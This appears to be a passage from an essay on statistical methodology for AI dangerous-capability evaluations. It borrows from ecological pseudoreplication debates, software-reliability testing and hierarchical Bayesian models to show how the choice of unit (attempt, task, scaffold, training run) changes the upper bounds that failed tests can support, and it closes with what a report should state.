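The ecologist Lauri Oksanen defended such experiments in 2001 and called pseudoreplication a "pseudoissue". Oksanen argued that if a theory predicts the result, one treated system and one control are normally enough, because the experiment only checks whether the prediction came true. On this view, replication matters only if the predicted effect is so weak that background noise could hide it. Even then, other researchers can supply the replication later through meta-analysis, which pools the results of separate studies.

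Hurlbert, in *On misinterpretations of pseudoreplication and related matters* (2004), replied that he had never condemned unreplicated experiments as such. He agreed that some had advanced science, especially those with dramatic effects. He objected to significance tests that use the variation within each lake to judge a treatment. Two lakes are never exactly alike, so a test with enough measurements will show a difference even if the treatment did nothing.

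Suppose the true averages of two untreated lakes differ by a fifth of the standard deviation of a single measurement. A standard test would call the difference significant about 11% of the time with 25 measurements per lake, and more than 99% of the time with 1,000. If the researcher chose at random which lake to treat, the difference would have a 50% chance of being in the direction the theory predicted. Hurlbert considered this the weakest kind of confirmation imaginable. He also doubted that meta-analysis would be much use on such noisy results.

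He also corrected the abstract of his 1984 paper, which had implied that a valid test for a treatment effect always requires replicated treatments. But if each of several plots receives a different amount of fertiliser, a researcher can fit a line to the yields and use the scatter around the line as the error term. By the same reasoning, a developer with one training run at each of several model sizes can test whether a skill improves with size. If some runs acquire the skill and others don't, the scatter grows and the test becomes less likely to detect the trend.

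In *Pseudoreplication is a pseudoproblem*, Schank and Koehnle reject the concept altogether. They argue that it rests on misunderstandings of statistical independence, control groups and the contexts in which researchers draw inferences. They add that other fields have handled similar problems with more advanced statistics, and that there are no universal criteria for accepting or rejecting an experiment.

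They have a point about universal criteria, since the same data can support one claim and not another. But advanced statistics cannot make up for missing units. Lazic and colleagues give the example of a researcher who weighs the brains of one male and one female mouse five times each. No analysis of those ten measurements can separate the effect of sex from individual differences between the two mice. An AI tester with one model from each of two training recipes has the same problem.

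Oksanen's defence works best for claims that a model has a capability. One model solving a hard hacking challenge is convincing evidence, like a dramatic change in one lake, because chance is a poor explanation for either. The defence works less well for claims that a model lacks a capability, because the expected result is that the model fails the test, and a weak test usually produces the same result.

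Ecologists do not have to deal with an adversary either. Hurlbert calls chance events that disturb an experiment "non-demonic intrusion". Replication and random assignment protect against these events because, unlike attackers, they do not target an experiment's weak point.

### One program

Software reliability is probably the closest of these fields to AI testing, because a program, like a model's weights, stays the same from one use to the next. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), point out that software does not wear out, so a program is either correct or incorrect. An incorrect program still fails at unpredictable times because its inputs are unpredictable.

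The unit is therefore the input, which engineers often call a demand. They define p as the probability that the program fails on a randomly chosen demand. If p is constant and the demands are independent, the formulas for repeated attempts apply, with a program's failure in place of a model's dangerous success. If a program handles n random demands without failing, the rule of three gives an upper bound on p.

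When a claim is about one program, the sample consists of inputs, so testing that program on many inputs is not pseudoreplication. Ten identical copies running on different inputs therefore provide ten times as much information per hour as one copy. But the bound applies only to that program, and only if the test inputs resemble those in real use.

### Many versions of the same program

Engineers have tried to make software more reliable by asking separate teams to write versions of a program from one specification. The versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority's answer. This works very well if the versions fail independently.

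Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, treat each version of a program as a random draw from all the versions that programmers might have written. Let v(x) be 1 if a given version fails on input x and 0 otherwise. The average of v(x) over the inputs that arrive in use is that version's failure probability. Let θ(x) be the share of all possible versions that fail on x. The average of θ(x) over the same inputs is the failure probability of a version picked at random.

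v differs from θ in the same way that an artifact differs from its training recipe. Eckhardt and Lee observe that engineers usually want to know how reliable their own device is, but predict this from tests on other devices of the same type. An AI tester usually has the opposite problem, with many results from one model and none from the others its recipe could produce.

The next step is the same as for repeated attempts at tasks of unequal difficulty, with versions in place of attempts. Averaged over all inputs, the chance that two independently drawn versions both fail is

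E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The versions therefore fail independently only if the variance is zero, which means that practically no input is harder than any other.

In each invented case below, a single version fails on an average of 0.5% of inputs. A three-version system fails when at least two of its versions fail. On an input where each version fails with probability θ, the system fails with probability 3θ² − 2θ³.

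| Where failures can occur | Share of versions that fail there | Two versions both fail | Three-version system fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| On every input | 0.5% | 0.0025% | 0.0075% |
| On 5% of inputs | 10% | 0.05% | 0.14% |
| On 1% of inputs | 50% | 0.25% | 0.5% |
| On 0.625% of inputs | 80% | 0.4% | 0.56% |

In the first case, voting makes failures about 67 times rarer. In the third, it doesn't reduce failures, and in the last, it makes the system slightly worse than a single version, because most versions get the difficult inputs wrong.

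Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program for a simple missile-defence problem and told them not to discuss it with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

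The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two of the tests, eight programs failed.

Many of the joint failures came from shared mistakes. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give a wrong answer when a computer keeps only a limited number of digits. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two arrangements. About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and each shared fault that Knight and Leveson had analysed involved programs from both universities. These were short programs by students, so the result may not hold for other software, but Butler and Finelli report that later experiments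 confirmed it.

Passing all 200 acceptance tests puts a 95% upper bound of about 1.5% on a program's failure rate. All 27 programs turned out to be below that bound, but the million tests still exposed faults in 21 of them.

Models from one training recipe may share weaknesses in the same way. The nine fine-tunes, for example, all missed the same 18 items. Testers need new tasks as well as new models, because if most models from a recipe can do a dangerous task that is not in the test, testers will miss it however many of those models they examine.

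### How much testing can prove

Engineers sometimes want a flight-control system to have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Butler and Finelli calculated that one copy of a system that just meets this target would run for about 1.1 million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average. AI testers can run more copies, but even a million would take about 14 months, on average, to produce one failure.

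Fixing faults does not avoid the problem, because each repair produces a new program with little or no test record. Engineers can extrapolate from how the failure rate falls as they remove bugs, as Butler and Finelli did for a program whose failure rate had dropped from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% over six stages of debugging. Even if the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

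Engineers who rely on several versions must instead show that the versions fail independently, which is also difficult. Suppose each of three versions fails once in 10,000 hours. If they fail independently, two should fail together about once in 33 million hours. If two actually failed together once in 10 million hours, the assumption of independence would be wrong, but engineers would have to test for more than a thousand years to have a reasonable chance of seeing one joint failure. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can refute independence at ordinary levels of reliability but can never confirm it at very high ones.

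Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, look back on a paper they submitted in 1990, which reached a similar conclusion about how little testing can prove. A short calculation gives a sense of the limit. Suppose someone begins with no idea of p and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n demands without a failure, the probability that the next n will also pass without one is

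(n + 1) / (2n + 1),

or about one half. On the same assumption, a tester who has seen a model fail 1,200 attempts at dangerous tasks should give only about even odds that it will fail the next 1,200.

Safety standards reflect these limits. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, recommends statistical testing but states that it can hardly ever demonstrate extremely high reliability. Under a 1991 draft guide from Britain's nuclear inspectors, nobody could assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Testers can check a failure rate of one in 10,000 by running about 30,000 demands without a failure.

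### When an opponent chooses the inputs

Eckhardt and Lee assume that inputs arrive independently and always from the same distribution. This assumption is reasonable for an aircraft's sensors, but not for an attacker, who can choose each prompt after reading the model's last answer.

Random testing puts an upper bound on the share of ordinary inputs on which a program fails. But an attacker needs to find only one such input, however rare in ordinary use, to trigger the failure every time. In one of Knight and Leveson's programs, the mistake about straight lines caused only 37 failures in a million random tests, but an opponent who knew of it could have looked for inputs that triggered it.

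Attackers can also change the system by fine-tuning the model or building a new scaffold, and each change alters which inputs belong to F.

AI testers can account for an attacker by treating a whole search as one demand. They could give independent red teams the skills, budget and time of a plausible attacker and record whether each team gets the model to do the dangerous task. If 59 teams all failed, the 95% upper bound on the chance that another team of the same kind would succeed would be just under 5%. Attackers with a different background might still think of a method that all 59 teams had overlooked, since people who work separately can miss the same things, as many of Knight and Leveson's programmers did.

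## What upper bound do the same results give under each choice of unit?

Suppose a company tests one model, from one training run, on 40 hacking challenges. The testers use three scaffolds and give the model ten attempts at each challenge with each scaffold. All 1,200 attempts fail.

If n independent units all fail, the 95% upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the formula behind the rule of three. These results contain 1,200 attempts, 40 tasks, three scaffolds and one training run, so they give four different bounds:

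| Unit | Number | 95% upper bound | What the bound limits | Assumption it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt | 1,200 | 0.25% | This model's average success rate on these tasks with these scaffolds | Attempts do not affect one another |
| Task | 40 | 7.2% | The share of tasks from the same source that this model would solve at least once in 30 such attempts | The testers drew the tasks at random from that source |
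| Scaffold | 3 | 63% | The share of comparable scaffolds with which this model would solve any of these tasks in 400 attempts | The scaffolds are random draws from the comparable ones |
| Training run | 1 | 95% | The share of the recipe's runs whose model would succeed at least once in the same test | The run is a random draw from the recipe's possible runs |

The bound for attempts treats the challenges and scaffolds as fixed. It holds even if some challenges are harder than others, but it limits only the average success rate over the 120 pairings of challenge and scaffold. The bound is 0.75% for a single scaffold, which has 400 failures, and 26% for a single pairing, which has only ten, so an attacker who knew the best pairing might succeed quite often.

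The bound for tasks counts each challenge once, so it is unaffected by correlation between attempts at the same challenge, but it does depend on how the testers chose the challenges. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) models benchmark tasks as independent draws from a population, but warns that this is an assumption. It may fail if the designers picked tasks deliberately or included related ones, and extra attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix. If the 40 challenges came from ten competitions, and those within each competition were very similar, a cautious tester would count ten units and report an upper bound of 26% instead of 7.2%.

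Random sampling is harder to defend for scaffolds because engineers design and select them. The 63% is also easy to confuse with the 25% from the 1/(n + 1) argument for three scaffolds. The 25% is an upper limit on how often, over many tests of this kind, three scaffolds would all fail and a fourth would succeed, while the 63% is the largest share of working scaffolds that is plausible after three failures.

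The bound for training runs is almost useless. Even if 95% of runs produced a model with the ability, the company might have tested a model from the other 5%.

More attempts per pairing would lower only the first bound. Doubling them from ten to twenty would lower it from 0.25% to 0.12%. Doubling the tasks to 80 would lower the second bound to 3.7%, doubling the scaffolds to six would lower the third to 39%, and adding a second training run would lower the last to 78%.

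### Why the four bounds do not conflict

The upper bounds of 0.25% and 63% can both be correct because they apply to different quantities. Suppose half of all comparable scaffolds would let the model solve some of these challenges. There is a one in eight chance that the three scaffolds the testers chose would all come from the other half. In that case, the model's success rate with those three scaffolds would be zero, which is below 0.25%, and the share of all comparable scaffolds that work would be 50%, which is below 63%.

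Real evaluations show similar gaps. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed nine benchmarks from Kapoor and colleagues' leaderboard. It measured reliability, on a scale from 0 to 1, as how far a ranking reflects lasting differences rather than the particular conditions of the test. From the same scores, reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for rankings of complete systems, each a model with its scaffold, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for rankings of the models themselves. The scaffold's effect is part of what a buyer of a complete system wants to know, but it counts as error for someone comparing models.

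When a claim covers new units at several levels, the level with the fewest tested units sets the bound. If the company's claim covers new challenges attempted with new scaffolds, the bound is 63%, the same as for new scaffolds alone. Testing 40 challenges does not lower it, because success might depend entirely on the scaffold. If 63% of scaffolds let the model solve every challenge and the rest let it solve none, three scaffolds would all fail 5% of the time. If the claim also covers other training runs, the bound is 95%.

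### One statistical model for every level

Analysts do not have to choose a single level when they analyse the data. A hierarchical model has a term for each level and estimates them together. For the invented test, a simple version is

log-odds of success = μ + R + S + T.

The log-odds of a success rate p are ln(p / (1 − p)). Effects can be added on this scale without producing a rate below 0% or above 100%. The average log-odds are μ, and R, S and T are the amounts by which this training run, scaffold and task differ from average. These three amounts are assumed to follow normal distributions with mean zero and standard deviations σ_R, σ_S and σ_T. A fuller version would add terms for combinations, because a scaffold may suit some tasks better than others.

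After fitting the statistical model, the analyst chooses which terms to keep and which to draw again, and this choice determines what the claim covers. Keeping all the fitted terms gives a claim about the tested tasks and scaffolds. Drawing a new T gives a claim about new tasks, and drawing a new S or R extends the claim to new scaffolds or training runs. For a given claim, a level is fixed if the claim covers only the tested units and random if those units stand for a larger population.

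Two government bodies have promoted models of this kind for AI testing. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework and software from the UK AI Security Institute. The framework groups repeats within items, items within subdomains, subdomains within domains, and domains within each language model. In its examples, the effects of tasks, domains and language models come from shared distributions, so they are random in the sense above. Analysts can add scaffolds, but the standard hierarchy has no level for training runs. Its top level consists of finished products such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These differ in company, recipe and size, so the spread between them is a poor estimate of the spread between runs of one recipe.

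One of the examples shows how much a higher level can widen an estimate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, with estimated success rates of 47% and 84%. Because most of the questions tested reasoning, pooling them all would give an average of about 78%, with a tiny margin of error. The hierarchical model put overall performance midway between the two domains, with an interval wide enough to cover both. The interval is that wide because two domains are very few for estimating performance in general, even though 8,000 questions are plenty for estimating performance within those two.

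Another example supports counting tasks instead of attempts. Luettgau and colleagues gave four language models about ten attempts at each of GAIA's 165 tasks. On most tasks, a model either passed every time or failed every time, so further attempts would have added little information.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, as report AI 800-3 in February 2026. The report distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all potential questions similar to those in the benchmark. Questions are therefore fixed for the first measure and random for the second, as in the first two rows of the table. Neither measure extends to other scaffolds or training runs.

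Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three benchmarks. According to NIST's *New Report*, which announced the work, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The analysis also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A group of models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, one about reading tables and the other about logical fallacies. The models were more consistent on each table question but varied more between table questions. Repeating the table questions would therefore add less to a claim about new questions than repeating the fallacy questions.

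Hardy and colleagues treat scaffolds as random too, which lets them calculate what extra tasks can achieve. For t tasks and s scaffolds, the reliability of a ranking of models is

V_M / [V_M + V_MT/t + V_MS/s + V_E/(ts)].

V_M is the variance between models that persists across tasks and scaffolds. V_MT and V_MS measure how much the differences between models vary by task and by scaffold, and V_E is the remaining variance. As t grows without limit, the two terms divided by t vanish, but V_MS/s remains. The nine benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds each, and even infinitely many similar tasks would have raised reliability by at most 0.097. On a test of web browsing, reliability would have risen from 0.148 to 0.153. These figures concern rankings, not upper bounds, but the invented test has the same weakness. Adding 10,000 challenges to it would not show what a fourth scaffold could do.

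### Where the variance between runs has to come from

With only one training run, μ and R appear in the data only as a sum. The same 1,200 failures would be expected whether the recipe rarely produces the ability or this run turned out unusually weak. The analyst therefore has to supply a prior for σ_R, which is a statement of what values are plausible before seeing the data.

The choice of σ_R matters a great deal. Suppose the tested model is typical of its recipe and succeeds in 0.25% of attempts. A model two standard deviations above average would succeed in 0.3% of attempts if σ_R is 0.1, 1.8% if it is 1, and 50% if it is 3. About one training run in 44 would produce a model at least that far above average. Luettgau and colleagues used a prior with a scale of 0.1 for differences between language models in an example with thousands of questions. They had two models, so the data could at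 least correct the prior. Data from one training run can't correct it, so an analyst who assumed 0.1 would get a reassuring answer about the recipe whatever the truth was.

Software will still produce an estimate. Hardy and colleagues point out that priors can yield figures for comparisons the data barely support, but cannot replace the missing observations. Other runs are the best source for σ_R. *From tests to effect sizes* (Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos, 2025) treats each fine-tuning run as a draw from all the sets of weights that fine-tuning could have produced, so repeating the fine-tuning gives a direct estimate of the spread. For example, the three runs that taught an Alibaba model to reason in Greek had a standard deviation of about 0.22 on the log-odds scale, excluding any variation from pretraining.

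Luettgau and colleagues suggest basing priors on experience with models from the same family or developer. This is sensible for predicting an ordinary benchmark score but riskier for predicting a new dangerous ability.

The bell curve may also be the wrong shape, since runs can split into two groups, as the small models of Zhao and colleagues did. Luettgau and colleagues had the same problem with GAIA's tasks. They predicted the results better with a model that gave each task its own success rate, drawn from a distribution that can concentrate near 0% and 100%, than with one that did not. An analyst with data from many training runs could give each run its own success rate in the same way.

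When every attempt fails, even the variances for tasks and scaffolds have to come from priors. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares four ways to calculate uncertainty. Methods that ignored the hierarchy gave biased estimates, and hierarchical Bayesian models gave the most stable ones on a test of agents. Two of the other methods were bootstraps, which repeatedly resample the data. On the invented results, every resample would contain only failures, so a bootstrap interval would run from 0% to 0%. A hierarchical model would give a wider interval, but only because of its prior.

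An ordinary prior could produce a bad upper bound. In the example with two domains, the prior for the overall level puts 95% of its weight on success rates between 12% and 88%. That suits question-answering benchmarks but not an ability that may appear once in a thousand attempts. When every attempt fails, the four simple bounds are better because they require no prior. A hierarchical model becomes more useful if the testers add easier challenges that the AI model sometimes solves. The analyst can then estimate how much tasks and scaffolds vary, but applying those estimates to the hard challenges assumes similar variation there.

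### When doubt about elicitation matters more

All these bounds apply only to the elicitation the testers used, so doubts about whether that elicitation was good enough weaken any claim that the model lacks the ability.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined how such doubts add up by applying a method called Assurance 2.0 to the cyberattack safety case by Goemans and colleagues. An analyst assigns a probability to each basic premise. If the premises are independent and the conclusion needs all of them, the conclusion's probability is the product of the premises' probabilities. A more cautious method adds up the doubt in each premise (1 minus its probability) and subtracts the total from 1. With seven premises at 95% each, the product is 70% and the cautious figure is 65%. To reach 95% overall, each of the seven premises needs a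 probability of about 99.3%.

Their worked example had seven such components and concerned how quickly a developer could detect a new kind of attack and take the system offline. The same arithmetic applies to an argument from failed tests, whose premises include good proxy tasks, competent red teams and adequate elicitation. Testers can easily strengthen the statistical premise. At 99.3% confidence, the 1,200 failures give an upper bound of 0.41% for attempts, and about 800 more failures would bring it back to 0.25%. But more attempts with the same scaffolds, however many, would not give 99.3% confidence that the elicitation was adequate.

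To see how much this matters, suppose there is a 20% chance that the elicitation was inadequate and that a capable attacker would then succeed in 10% of attempts. Suppose also that if the elicitation was adequate, the true rate is as high as the bound allows. The attacker's expected success rate is

0.8 × 0.25% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.2%.

If the model failed all of 12,000 attempts instead of 1,200, the bound would fall to 0.025% and the expected rate to 2.0%. Keeping the 1,200 attempts and halving the chance that elicitation was inadequate would lower the expected rate to 1.2%. Even a 2.5% chance of inadequate elicitation would add 0.25 percentage points, as much as the entire bound from 1,200 attempts. A company with money for more testing should therefore spend it on better elicitation.

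Assurance 2.0 is stricter than this calculation because, under it, strong evidence for one premise cannot make up for an unresolved objection to another. Barrett and colleagues call such an objection a defeater and explain that it leaves the affected claim, and every claim that rests on it, unsupported. The developer has to refute the objection, change the system or the argument, or explicitly accept the residual risk. Their checklist includes the case where a developer learns that similar evaluation methods have missed abilities before, which should lower its confidence in its own method.

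The probabilities are much less solid than the logic. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 safety practitioners, 13 of whom had a negative view of numerical confidence methods. They also used a panel of 50 simulated experts to estimate how likely various objections were to hold. For the objection that combined scores miss real capabilities, the panel's estimate was 68%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across ten repetitions. But all 50 experts were copies of GPT-4o-mini playing different roles, so the small spread shows that the procedure is repeatable, not that 68% is right. The panel had done well on 100 forecasting questions, which is some evidence in its favour, but those questions were not about AI evaluations. Barrett and colleagues expect that developers could resolve most of the objections with more work.

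### What a report should state

NIST's draft guidance *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, open for comment until March 2026, described consistent evaluation practices as only beginning to emerge. Hardy and colleagues recommend stating whether a result concerns a model or a complete system, and whether readers should interpret it as a ranking or an absolute score. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* adds that researchers need to settle the unit of analysis before they fix the design. Settling it first stops a company from choosing the unit with the most flattering bound after running the test.

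For a claim that a model lacks an ability, readers need to know:

- which tasks, scaffolds and models the claim covers, including any that nobody tested;
- how many tasks, scaffolds, attempts and training runs the test included, and how the testers chose them;
- how many scaffolds and fine-tunes the testers tried and discarded;
- the exact model version, the temperature and the budget for each attempt;
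- the number of successes for each pairing of task and scaffold, with a separate count of attempts lost to technical faults;
- the unit behind the upper bound and the confidence level;
- for a hierarchical model, which levels are fixed or random, what the priors are, and how much the answer changes under other reasonable priors;
- which doubts about the tasks or the elicitation remain unresolved.

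Most of this can go in an appendix, but the claim should make the unit clear. For the invented test, the company could write: "Our released model failed all 1,200 attempts at 40 challenges that we drew at random from our pool, with ten attempts per challenge on each of three scaffolds. We are 95% confident that it would solve no more than 7.2% of the pool's challenges within 30 such attempts. This bound does not cover other scaffolds, fine-tuned versions or models from other training runs."
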